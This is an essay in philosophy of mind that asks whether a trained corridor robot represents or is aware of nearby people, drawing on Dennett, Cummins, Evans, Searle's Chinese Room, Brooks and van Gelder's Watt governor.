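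*Representation in large language models* rejects the third criterion, error. Shea and Harding include it because a correct representation should help to explain success, and a mistaken one failure. The paper replies that neither explains anything alone. In the corridor, Robot B may register the woman correctly and still bump into her because a wheel slips, or mistake the umbrella stands for a person and still get past them without trouble. That may be a good reason to leave error off a checklist for finding representations, but there must still be some difference between a false state and a merely noisy one, and the inverted unit showed that covariation doesn't provide it.

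Philosophers also disagree about how many uses a state must have to count as a representation. Ward (2026) argues that a directive state, one that steers what the system does, represents only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. By this standard, a unit that could only slow the wheels would not represent anything. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* argues instead that even a state whose job is to pair one input with one output may carry information that the animal needs, and that researchers could show this by changing the information while leaving the state's causal role unchanged. The second view seems right that inflexible systems can contain representations, but it is much harder to tell a representation from a relay when a state drives only one response.

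### The chess program and its queen

Perhaps nobody needs to look inside the system. The designer of a chess program once complained to the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

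Dennett distinguishes several ways to predict what a machine will do. *The Intentional Stance* illustrates the first two with a chess computer. Someone who takes the physical stance considers the electronics, and someone who takes the design stance considers how the program works. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the machine has beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever is sensible given them. Dennett holds that a system we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs, in the only sense that matters.

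This means we can set aside what training produced in Robot B. Suppose "it has noticed her and wants to leave her some room" correctly predicts what the robot does when she stops, drifts across the corridor or turns back for her keys. Then Robot B believes she is there, just as much as Robot A does.

Taking the intentional stance doesn't mean attributing beliefs about people to everything that moves. Describing the two-constant robot as having such beliefs fails at the first pillar, which the robot treats just as it would a person. "It wants to keep away from the nearest surface" describes the robot better. Dennett calls his position a mild form of realism. Sober explains in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* that Dennett takes a pattern in some data to be real when a rule can generate the data in fewer symbols than listing them would take.

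Realists about representation object that the same useful description may be true of very different machines. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) shows this by describing several ways in which the designer's remark could be true of a chess program.

One chess program has a rule to make a goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so the program forms the goal of deploying the queen while it runs, even though nobody wrote that goal into the code. A second program evaluates moves by its lesser pieces first and moves the queen only if none of them scores well. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, so it brings the queen out too soon. A third has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in this case the goal of bringing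 out the queen is really the opponent's. A fourth executes an instruction to deploy the queen early.

All four bring the queen out against strong players. Against a timid beginner, the third would probably keep it back and the fourth would bring it out as usual. The designer's remark would then no longer fit one of them, and we couldn't tell which from the remark alone.

The examples help to separate the terms "explicit", "implicit" and "tacit". A system represents something explicitly when a distinct state in it has that content, as Robot A's list entry does. Information is implicit when no state has that content but the system's other states, or the stage its processing has reached, guarantee it. If Robot A starts its passing routine only after the detector has found someone, the running routine carries the information that someone is there. Tacit representation is supposed to lie in how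 the whole system is disposed to behave, as when people say that Robot B's weights "know" how to pass a pedestrian.

Ramsey rejects the tacit kind, arguing that it confuses a representation with a disposition. Cummins is nearly as strict, and compares the fourth program to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. For Cummins, a state is a belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and revise it in light of evidence. The fourth program has such states for the positions of the pieces but not for the rule about the queen.

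Some information can lie partly in the surroundings. Cummins notes that directions consisting only of left and right turns and junctions to count will bring a visitor to a particular house without giving its location. Similarly, if people in Robot B's building nearly always walk on the robot's right, a robot that keeps to the left wall will leave them room to pass without registering any of them. It would seem much less considerate in a building where people walk on its left.

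The realist objection is a good one, and *On cognitive modeling and other minds* supports it on methodological grounds, arguing that a model's fit to behaviour is not strong evidence for any particular cognitive process. But the dispute about Robot B is over whether it represents the woman, so nobody needs to find the rule "leave people a metre of room" stored inside it. That rule corresponds to the one about the queen, and Robot A may not store it either. The woman corresponds to a chess piece, and even the fourth program represents the pieces.

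### One state behind many responses

One way to look for a representation that no engineer labelled is to adapt a test for knowledge of language that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1981. Imagine a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences such as "John is bald". One theory of a speaker lists the meanings of all hundred sentences separately. Another lists the meanings of the twenty words and adds a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to the same sentences, so those meanings alone don't show which theory the speaker tacitly knows.

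Evans thought the question had an answer. If the speaker tacitly knows the meanings of the words, a single internal state helps cause their understanding of all ten sentences about John. Someone who forgot what "John" meant would lose their understanding of all ten at once, and someone who learned a new name from one sentence could understand nine more. If the speaker knows the sentences separately, neither should happen. Martin Davies developed the idea in 1987 by requiring the causes inside the speaker to have the same structure as the derivations in the theory. Heal (1994) calls this the best account of tacit knowledge then available.

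This makes tacit knowledge much more than a disposition to get things right, so Ramsey's complaint about confusing the two does not apply. It is still not belief. Evans held that a belief can serve many projects, while tacit knowledge of what words mean serves only speaking and understanding.

Andrew Whiten reached a similar idea by asking whether apes understand other minds or only react to behaviour. In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996), he points out that mind-reading must be a special kind of behaviour-reading, because an animal has only the other's behaviour and surroundings to go on. Likewise, one can't dismiss Robot B on the grounds that it "only responds to patterns in the scan", because Robot A's detector has nothing else to work with either.

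Whiten proposes that an animal's reading of another's state of mind works as an intervening variable, a single internal state linking many causes to many effects. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) describes this as grouping a variety of causes and effects under a common internal code.

#### Twenty links or nine

Suppose four cues in the scans indicate a person: two leg-width shapes side by side, the rhythm in which those shapes merge and separate, movement at walking pace relative to the walls, and appearance from a doorway. Suppose also that a considerate robot responds in five ways: it slows down, shifts sideways, avoids cutting across the person's path, stops where the corridor narrows, and waits before speeding up again.

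One way to wire this is to connect every cue to every response. If $c_i$ is the strength of cue $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from that cue to response $j$, then each response is

$$r_j = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_{ij}\, c_i$$

This takes 4 × 5 = 20 links. The other way is to let all the cues feed one internal state $s$, which then drives all the responses:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{4} a_i\, c_i, \qquad r_j = b_j\, s$$

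Now there are 4 links in and 5 out, which makes 9.

With one response, the shared state would take 5 links instead of 4, so a single behaviour is weak evidence of what lies behind it. Hoffman (2003) makes the corresponding point about Whiten's argument in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*. In simple cases, the explanation without mental states is more economical, but the advantage shifts to the one with mental states as the network of stimuli and responses becomes more complex.

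The two designs can behave identically. If we substitute the formula for $s$ into the one for $r_j$, the shared design acts like a direct design with $w_{ij} = a_i b_j$. For example, if the walking rhythm feeds the shared state with strength 0.5 and the state drives slowing with strength 0.8, a direct link of strength 0.4 has the same effect. A robot with 20 such links would behave the same as the robot with the shared state in every corridor, as long as both stayed intact and learned nothing new.

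Cutting a link affects the two designs differently. In the shared design, if an engineer cuts the link from the walking rhythm to the shared state, the rhythm no longer affects any of the five responses, though the other three cues work as before. Cutting the link from the shared state to slowing would stop the robot from slowing for any of the four cues. In the direct design, cutting the link from the rhythm to slowing means the robot still shifts sideways for the rhythm but doesn't slow for it. No single cut in the shared design could remove just that one pairing.

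The two designs also differ in how they learn. The scanner detects wheels but no walking legs when a person uses a wheelchair, so the robot may fail to respond. Suppose the engineers train it to slow down for wheelchairs and correct only its speed. The direct design gains a twenty-first link, but the robot still cuts across in front of wheelchair users. In the shared design, if the new link runs to $s$, the robot also shifts sideways, waits and makes its other responses to people, though nobody trained it to do these things for wheelchairs.

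| Change | Twenty direct links | One shared state |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one link from the walking rhythm | Lose 1 of 20 cue-response pairings | Lose 5 of 20 |
| Cut one link into slowing | Lose 1 of 20 | Lose 4 of 20 |
| Hold the shared state at zero | No such state | Lose all 20 |
| Train slowing for wheelchairs | Slowing only | All five responses, if the new link runs to the shared state |

The condition in the last row is needed because training might instead add a shortcut from wheelchairs directly to slowing, even in a robot that has a shared state. Success on the untrained responses is therefore good evidence for a shared state, but failure is weaker evidence against one.

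#### Does economy show that the state exists?

Simplicity can favour either side, so arguing from it can't replace evidence from damage. *Snipping or Editing?* describes how, in the debate about chimpanzees, the behaviour-reading explanation can seem simpler because it leaves out an intervening variable, the animal's belief about another's mind.

Sober shows how to weigh this with the Akaike criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the observed data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. The direct model has 20 parameters, and the shared model has 8, because doubling every $a_i$ and halving every $b_j$ changes nothing, which makes one of its nine strengths redundant. With 12 more parameters, the direct model scores higher only if it gives the data a probability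 more than $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times as high.

That is a reason to prefer the shared model for predicting the robot, but it doesn't prove that the robot contains the state, since Sober stresses that the criterion can favour a model that everyone knows is false. Clatterbuck concludes in *Using causal models to think about mindreading* that such criteria show the advantages of intervening variables but don't provide a way to test for them. Researchers who study apes often have little else to go on, but Robot B's engineers can test for the state by cutting the links.

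Even a shared state might not be about people. In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*, a commentator objects that an animal could track a supposed intervening state from cues in behaviour and the situation, so tracking it wouldn't show that the animal understands minds. One could similarly say that $s$ stands only for "something that walks". The wiring shows that the robot relies on a single state, but not what that state represents. For that, we need to ask Shea's question about which relation explains the robot's success. The answer may be imprecise. If no dogs ever entered the corridor during training, there may be no fact about whether $s$ represents people or anything with moving legs.

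### Representations spread over many units

Nothing in this argument requires $s$ to be a single unit. Let $p$ be 1 when a person is near and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be 1 when a door stands open and 0 otherwise. Suppose two units in Robot B have the activations

$$h_1 = p + q, \qquad h_2 = p - q$$

Neither unit is a good person detector. The first becomes active when a door is open and no one is there, and the second falls to zero when a person walks past an open door. But half their sum is exactly $p$. If all five responses depend on that sum, the pair serves as the shared state. An engineer who checked the units one at a time could easily miss it.

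Damage still has the telltale effect of weakening all five responses together. If the engineer holds $h_1$ at zero, half the sum becomes $(p - q)/2$. All five responses to a person then drop to half their strength when the doors are closed and vanish when one is open. If the representation were spread over several hundred units, losing one would probably weaken all five responses slightly.

So the claim that Robot B has no representation of people is an empirical claim about a trained network. To establish it, the engineers would have to read the network's activity with probes, change it with interventions, and show that no pattern of activity plays the shared role. It isn't enough that they never built in a representation of people or that they can't find a "person unit". Robot B might still turn out to be like the systems that the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Tim van Gelder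 used to argue that skilled action doesn't require representations.

Parts of a network can do something other than represent. Each of the 20 direct links, for example, carries information about people, but none stands in for a person. Still, it is easy to assume that the parts must be representations. As a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, Ramsey kept asking how the nodes of neural networks were supposed to function as representations, and people often shrugged and asked what else the nodes could be doing.

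A real network could also fall between the two designs. Slowing and shifting sideways might depend on a shared state, while each of the other three responses depends on its own cues. Robot B would then represent the woman when it makes room for her, but use something more like the two-constant rule to decide whether to cut across her path.

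## The Chinese Room argument applied to awareness of people

Suppose the engineers open up Robot B and find a state that, by Shea's standard, represents the woman in the corridor. John Searle would have denied that it represents her. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that running a program is never enough to make a machine's states about anything.

### The man in the room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a human reader will infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer by using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some people held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this view strong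 AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers only as useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with rules for which characters to pass back out of the room. He can follow the rules because they identify each character by its shape alone, which is what he means by "formal". The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes back answers, but he doesn't know this.

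After a while his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and understands nothing of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the core of this in three steps, which come to roughly the following:

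1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle added a more general argument: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is never enough for content, so no program is enough for a mind. The Chinese Room is meant to support the premise that form alone is not enough.

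### From Chinese to people

The three steps are easy to rewrite for the corridor:

1. If strong AI is true of awareness, there is a program that makes any system that runs it aware of the people nearby.
2. A man could run that program and still not be aware of those people.
3. Therefore strong AI is false of awareness.

The opening premise is harder to accept here than in the original argument, because being aware of a person requires that person to be there, whereas someone can understand Chinese alone on a desert island. If the engineers run Robot B's network at night on last month's scans, it runs the same program, but there is no one in the corridor for it to be aware of. A defender of machine awareness would more plausibly say that a system becomes aware by running the program while a scanner supplies the inputs and the outputs drive the wheels.

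We can test the premise about the man by imagining him in a windowless room with Robot B's weights printed in binders. If the scanner takes 720 readings per scan and the network uses the last five scans, every command starts from 3,600 numbers. If the first layer has 100 units, he has to do 360,000 multiplications before he gets to the second layer. At five seconds each, they would take him about three weeks without sleep, but the woman and the robot meet in 1.5 seconds.

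Daniel Dennett thinks that slowness of this kind matters, because a system that can't keep up with its changing surroundings isn't intelligent in practice. The objection is stronger for moving through a corridor than for holding a conversation, because swerving too late causes a collision, while a late reply can still answer the question. Tim Maudlin replies that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition on thinking. Searle could also avoid the objection by stipulating that the man in the room works very fast.

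Suppose the man turns the incoming numbers into wheel commands fast enough to give the woman her metre of room. He has mere sensitivity to her, so the premise is false for that notion of awareness. But he doesn't know what the calculations are for, and he doesn't believe that anybody is there. He can't mention her or reason about her, and he has no experience of her. The premise therefore seems to be true for fact-awareness, access awareness and experience.

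The same seems true if the binders contain Robot A's program. Partway through, the man writes 3, 0.4 and 1.2 on a card, under a heading in a script he can't read, and then uses the card in further calculations. If he were curious, he might notice how smoothly the numbers change and guess that they are positions. The philosopher Tim Crane similarly suggests that Searle would probably work out what the Chinese symbols mean if he began to act among Chinese people. Robot B's unlabelled activations would be much harder to decipher. But in either case the man would learn about the woman by deciphering the numbers, which is more than running the program.

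### Cameras and wheels

Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They propose to put it in a body with a camera and limbs, so that it can perceive and act. Searle answers that this concedes his point, because it adds causal relations with the world to symbol manipulation. He also thinks the addition produces no understanding. Searle imagines the man inside the robot, where some of the symbols the man receives come from its camera and some of those he hands out drive its motors. Like the man with the binders, he knows neither of these facts and has only gained more symbols to match.

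Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program isn't enough for having beliefs, but disagreed about the robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor argued in 1980 that a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. A man sitting in the robot's head may be the wrong connection, but that doesn't mean every other connection would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which ones were right. In 1991 he went further, arguing that a setup with a man in the middle doesn't run the program at all, because each symbol has to cause the next one directly. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of all.

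Fodor's earlier argument is better. The man's ignorance may not be good evidence of what the symbols are about. A telegram in Hungarian can be about a wedding even if the clerk who passes it on knows no Hungarian. Searle could reply that the telegram is about the wedding only because its sender and recipient know Hungarian, whereas the robot's symbols have no sender or recipient who understands them.

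Fodor, Dretske and others later developed theories of what the right connections might be. Dretske's theory can separate the two robots, though perhaps not in the expected direction. He held that a state gets genuine content from a history of natural selection or learning, and he agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because people do the adding with them. Suppose that the engineers wrote Robot A's detector by hand but trained Robot B among pedestrians. Robot A's list entry would then lack genuine content, while a state in Robot B that training had shaped because it tracked people might have it.

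Searle would not accept any theory of this kind, because the content he has in mind is internal. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, quotes his claim that he could have exactly the same mental states if he were a brain in a vat, although most of them would be false. If a system has no such content by itself, connecting it to a scanner can't supply any. The robot reply therefore doesn't answer Searle, because it concerns a different kind of content.

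Awareness of a person, though, requires some connection to that person. A brain in a vat could have an experience just like that of seeing a woman approach, but it would not be aware of any woman, since none is there. Searle could accept this and insist that internal content is also necessary. The disagreement would then be about what has to be added to the scanner and wheels.

Most recent writing applies the argument to language models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field remains deeply divided about them. The paper connects Searle's argument to Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem. Harnad compared a system whose symbols are explained only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The paper also discusses Bender and Koller's 2020 octopus test, in which two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater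 cable. An octopus that taps the cable could learn to predict their replies without encountering what they are talking about. *Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) argues that an inherent ambiguity prevents language models from connecting words to definite concepts.

These arguments are about systems that learn from words, but Robot B receives no words. Its inputs are measured distances to surfaces, including the woman's legs, and its outputs change what it measures next. It therefore avoids the dictionary problem but not Searle's argument, since Searle treats digits from a sensor as symbols like any others.

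### Who would be aware, if not the man?

According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises everything and does all the calculations in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we might have to say that the stomach understands too, because it also processes information at some level of description.

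Memorising is harder to set up for a robot, because a man can memorise the weights but not the scanner or the wheels. Suppose the engineers strap the scanner to his shins, blindfold him, and read him the numbers through an earpiece. He calculates very fast and walks according to the results. He passes the woman a metre away without knowing she is there.

This man is a lot like TN, the blindsight patient who walked around obstacles that he didn't know about. Something in TN's brain registered the tripod, so a person can be unaware of information that some part of him has. Jack Copeland makes a similar point against Searle. Parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves, so some part of the man might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. This blocks Searle's inference, but it gives no reason to think that any part of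 the man is aware of the woman. Few people would say that the part of a fielder's brain that solves the equations is aware of the ball.

Defenders of the virtual mind reply say that the running program creates a new agent, distinct from both the man in the room and the whole system, much as one games console can run several characters. David Cole supports this by imagining that someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, or what it had for breakfast. The answers would express beliefs and memories that Searle doesn't have, so if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle. Maudlin thinks that Searle never answered this adequately. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting his consciousness.

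There is much less evidence for a separate agent in the corridor case. Robot B answers no questions, and its driving expresses no memories or opinions. At most, one could say that it moves as though somebody wanted to leave the woman some room, and that this somebody can't be the man, because he doesn't know she exists.

#### How does she know about anyone else?

When a colleague steps aside for the woman, she concludes from his behaviour that he has noticed her. According to the other minds reply, Robot B moves aside in the same way, so consistency seems to require the same conclusion about it. Searle answers that the problem is what we attribute to others when we say they have mental states, not how we know that they have them. He argues that what we attribute can't be just computation and its outputs, because these can occur without the mental state.

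Searle grants that if a robot behaved just like a human over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to think it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would give up that idea once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. We attribute mental states to dogs and apes, in his view, because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of similar stuff to us. The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks self-driving cars have refuted the Chinese Room argument, but Searle assumed perfect performance from the beginning, so good driving wouldn't have impressed him.

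The reply is more successful if noticing somebody consists in having information about them and being able to use it. Robot B actually swerves and gives the woman a metre of room, whereas a computer simulation of a rainstorm, as Searle points out, leaves nobody wet. An artificial heart also pumps blood, although it is made of different material from a natural one. If access awareness is a matter of what information does in a system, it may be more like pumping, which a machine can do, than like rain, which a computer can only simulate. Experience may not be like pumping, and Searle would say the same of being about something.

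### Symbols without meaning, and no symbols at all

Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is sound, but this may matter less than it seems for the comparison between the two robots.

The symbols in Searle's room stand for things, at least to the people outside, who know which character means "hamburger". Searle denies only that the symbols mean anything to the man in the room, or to a computer in his place. He writes that the computer's symbols "don't symbolize anything", and that any meaning they appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use the machine. Robot A fits this description well. Its engineers can read in its list that somebody is 3 metres ahead. On Searle's view, the entry is about the woman only to the engineers, not to the robot.

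Robot B may contain no entry of any kind, and so nothing whose meaning Searle could dispute. Nobody assigned a meaning to its activations, so they can't get one from its engineers, and perhaps no pattern among them corresponds to a person.

| Question | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything inside stand for the woman, even to an engineer? | Yes, the list entry | Not yet known |
| On Searle's view, does the program make anything inside about her for the robot itself? | No | No, whatever the engineers find |

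If the argument is sound, it counts against both robots equally. Searle doesn't support the view that only Robot A is aware of the woman because only Robot A has an entry about her. His point is that no formal principles would be enough, which he explicitly distinguishes from the claim that machines with the same inputs and outputs can work on different formal principles. If the argument is unsound, Robot A's entry may really be about the woman, but whether Robot B has anything comparable remains an open question.

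The two doubts also call for different kinds of evidence. Whether Robot B has a stand-in for the woman doesn't depend on who is looking. An engineer could label a unit in the robot as standing for her, but if nothing depends on that unit, holding it at zero won't change how the robot drives. Searle came to think that computation itself does depend on the observer, so that one could interpret even the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. Ned Block and others reply that a real computer, unlike a wall, would also have gone through the right steps if its inputs had been different. The engineers can check this kind of fact about Robot B by changing the scans.

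### Does a neural network escape the argument?

Robot B is a neural network, and Searle considered a similar system in 1980. According to the brain simulator reply, a program would understand Chinese if it copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and has the man open and close the valves. Chinese answers come out, but Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand them. Of his examples, this is the closest to Robot B, because no single pipe stands for a hamburger.

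The pipe version is also less convincing than the original room. In the room, Searle could say from his own point of view that he understood nothing, but here he has to rely on the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare this to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Searle later adapted the argument to neural networks, and Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, calls the new versions fallacious. If a gym full of people carried out a network's operations, none of them would need to understand Chinese, but that wouldn't show that the gym as a whole didn't understand it.

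Chalmers argues that the intuition behind the room applies mainly to traditional programs, in which the symbols being manipulated are also the representations. Such a program may contain a symbol labelled ELEPHANT, but it would run just as well if the label were APPLE. In many neural networks, the computation operates on single units and connections, while the representations are patterns across many units. Chalmers therefore limits Searle's principle to a single level, at which manipulating symbols doesn't give meaning to those same symbols. Without a limit of this kind, the principle would also rule out meaning in brains, because neurons follow the laws of physics regardless of meaning.

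Robot A is the more vulnerable of the two to this version of the argument. Its engineers could change the heading of its list from "person" to "trolley", and as long as they changed it everywhere, the robot would drive as before. By contrast, the pair of units discussed earlier had activations $p + q$ and $p - q$, where $p$ marked a person and $q$ an open door. A person alone gives the pattern (1, 1), and an open door alone gives (1, −1). If an engineer swapped the two patterns and left the rest of the network unchanged, the robot would brake for open doors and drive at people. Because the pattern is not an arbitrary label, Chalmers thinks it could carry meaning of its own.

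This can't show that Robot B has any such pattern. If training produced one dedicated person unit, Chalmers would classify that unit with the traditional symbols, alongside Robot A's list. He also concedes that symbols might get their meaning from how they interact with the rest of a system. That would help Robot A, whose planner uses the entry to predict where the woman will be. The numbers in the entry aren't arbitrary, since changing 3 metres to 1 would make the robot brake harder. So Chalmers gives a reason to think that lacking a labelled list doesn't make Robot B worse off, but little reason to rank it above Robot A.

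### What survives of Freedman's comparison

Freedman compared a pattern learned from inputs and outputs to the Chinese Room. The comparison holds in one respect, since in both cases an observer can't tell from correct outputs what produced them. The people outside the room don't know whether the answers come from a Chinese speaker or a man with a rule book. Similarly, someone watching Robot B can't tell whether its commands depend on a shared state, twenty separate links, or even an enormous table of stored responses.

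Searle tells us exactly what is in the room and claims that complete knowledge of the program still reveals no understanding, whereas Freedman's observer doesn't know what lies between the inputs and the outputs. Robot B's engineers can reduce this kind of ignorance by examining the network. Searle would regard whatever they found as more formal structure, but for someone who doesn't share his view, finding a state that tracks people and guides the robot's responses to them could make a large difference.

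### Searle's restatement in terms of consciousness

In 2010 Searle said the argument had shown that running a program isn't sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument was about understanding and doesn't directly support this. The link to consciousness comes from Searle's later view that a state can be about something only if it is at least potentially conscious. Harnad, who defends Searle against the systems reply, similarly holds that even a robot whose symbols were grounded in the world would lack feeling.

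If this is right, fact-awareness and access awareness both require at least the potential for experience. Even if a state in Robot B met Shea's standard for representing people, the robot would not be aware of anyone unless that state could be conscious. This would rule out the otherwise attractive intermediate position that a machine can have and use information about a person without feeling anything. It would also make it harder to say what a dog or a toddler understands, since we often credit them with some understanding without being clear about what they experience.

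Critics object that natural selection can only act on behaviour. If two animals always behaved identically but only one really understood anything, evolution couldn't favour that one. Training has the same limit, because a score based on Robot B's driving can't reward experience that doesn't affect the driving. This objection to Searle isn't decisive, because real understanding may be what results when evolution produces such behaviour using neurons, even if another mechanism could produce the same behaviour without understanding.

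Searle allowed that Martians might have intentionality with brains made of something else, and that people might build a machine that has it, provided the machine had the same causal powers as a brain. But he never specified those powers precisely enough for anyone to check whether Robot B has them.

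## Acting among people without representing them

Searle and most of his critics argued about whether anything inside a machine could be about the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a robot needed much internal representation. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Their parts worked in parallel and mostly responded to the world directly, instead of passing descriptions of it to one another. If a robot can move around an office this way, perhaps it can move among people this way too, and its skill would then not be evidence that it represents them.

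### Layers that run from sensor to motor

Robot A has the conventional design, with separate stages for detecting, planning and moving. Brooks divided his robots by activity, so that each layer connected sensors to motors and produced one kind of behaviour. In an early robot called Allen, the lowest layer prevented collisions. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had reflected it, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. The next layer picked a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third looked for distant open space and steered towards it. The lower layers kept running, so Allen still avoided collisions while it explored.

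Allen backed away from anyone who walked up to it, as if it were shy. It would have backed away from a rolling chair too, because its lowest layer responded only to echoes. Allen resembles the two-constant robot in this respect, but it also shows how much such rules can do when a few are stacked together.

Brooks summed up the approach by saying that the world is its own best model. A robot that can take another reading whenever it needs one has little use for a stored description, which may be out of date. Herbert, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, with no signal from the part that drove the robot up to the can. The stopped wheels took the place of a stored record that a can was in front.

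Stored descriptions can do harm in the corridor too. Suppose the woman turns into an office just after Robot A last detected her. If the robot keeps her entry for another second, it will swerve around empty floor, while a robot in Brooks's style would drive straight on.

Brooks did not rule out all representations. A historical review that shares the 1991 paper's title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He rejected explicit goals and the traditional kind of world model, which tracks individual things over time much as Robot A's list does, but he allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world". Robot B could therefore contain a partial model of the woman and still be the sort of robot Brooks had in mind.

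### Watt's governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued, more radically, that the mind may work less like a computer than like a device James Watt fitted to steam engines. An engine's flywheel speeds up when the machines it drives need less power and slows down when they need more, so something has to keep adjusting the steam valve to hold the speed constant.

Van Gelder first imagined how a programmer might control the flywheel's speed. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* sets out the steps. The device would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure and then in the valve, adjust the valve and start again. Each step passes a result to the next, as in Robot A.

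Watt's governor has no such steps. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects them to the valve, so rising arms let in less steam and the engine slows. If it slows too much, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up again.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the arms and the spindle, $\omega$ the speed of the spindle, $l$ the length of the arms, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $r$ a constant for friction. Then

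$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \omega^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

When the speed is steady and the arms have settled, this reduces to $\cos\theta = g/(l\omega^2)$. Arms 0.3 metres long settle at about 48 degrees when the spindle turns at 7 radians per second (about 67 turns a minute), and at about 59 degrees when it turns at 8 radians per second. Someone who knew the formula could work out the speed from the angle, so one might say that the angle represents the speed.

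Van Gelder thought this was a mistake. He pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that the word doesn't matter if those explanations rely on one thing standing in for another. The flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that could. For Bechtel, a representation carries information about something for a user. Here the arms carry information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve is the user.

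Van Gelder also objected that the angle doesn't match the speed except at equilibrium. Suppose a mill switches off half its looms and the spindle jumps from 7 to 8 radians per second. For a moment the arms are still at 48 degrees, the right angle for the old speed. As they rise, the valve closes and the speed starts to fall, so the angle keeps lagging behind the speed. Bechtel answers that a representation can lag behind its object and partly misrepresent it. His answer seems right, since Robot A's entry for the woman is also slightly out of date by the time the planner reads it.

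Van Gelder considered his deepest argument to be that the notion of representation is too simple to describe how the angle and the speed continuously determine each other. Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something and also help to change it. The corridor example supports Bechtel. If the woman steps aside because Robot A has moved, the entry in the list is still about her.

Bechtel's argument is the stronger one in these exchanges, but only because he sets a low standard for what counts as a representation. Ramsey would presumably class the arms with the firing pin of a gun. By Bechtel's standard, even the shortest distance $d$ in the two-constant robot represents something, because the rule for speed uses it as a measure of clearance. Robot B then almost certainly represents something, but it is still uncertain whether it represents people.

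### A person the scanner can't reach

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that the favourite examples of van Gelder's side were too easy, because the thing that matters is always present to guide the system, as the engine is for the governor. They called harder problems "representation-hungry". Some concern absent things, such as next week's meeting, and others concern abstract properties, such as being valuable, which coins, paintings and land may share without looking alike.

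A laser scanner can't detect a woman who has stepped behind a pillar. In the earlier example, she stays hidden for two seconds, and Robot B's input covers only the last half-second of scans. If those scans are the same as they would be in an empty corridor, Robot B's commands must be the same too, because its network gives only one output for each input. Robot B therefore can't be aware of the hidden woman in any sense that would affect what it does.

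A system that doesn't represent people might still be safe around them. If it slowed down at every pillar wide enough to hide somebody, it would take longer but would protect a person behind one without having any information about her.

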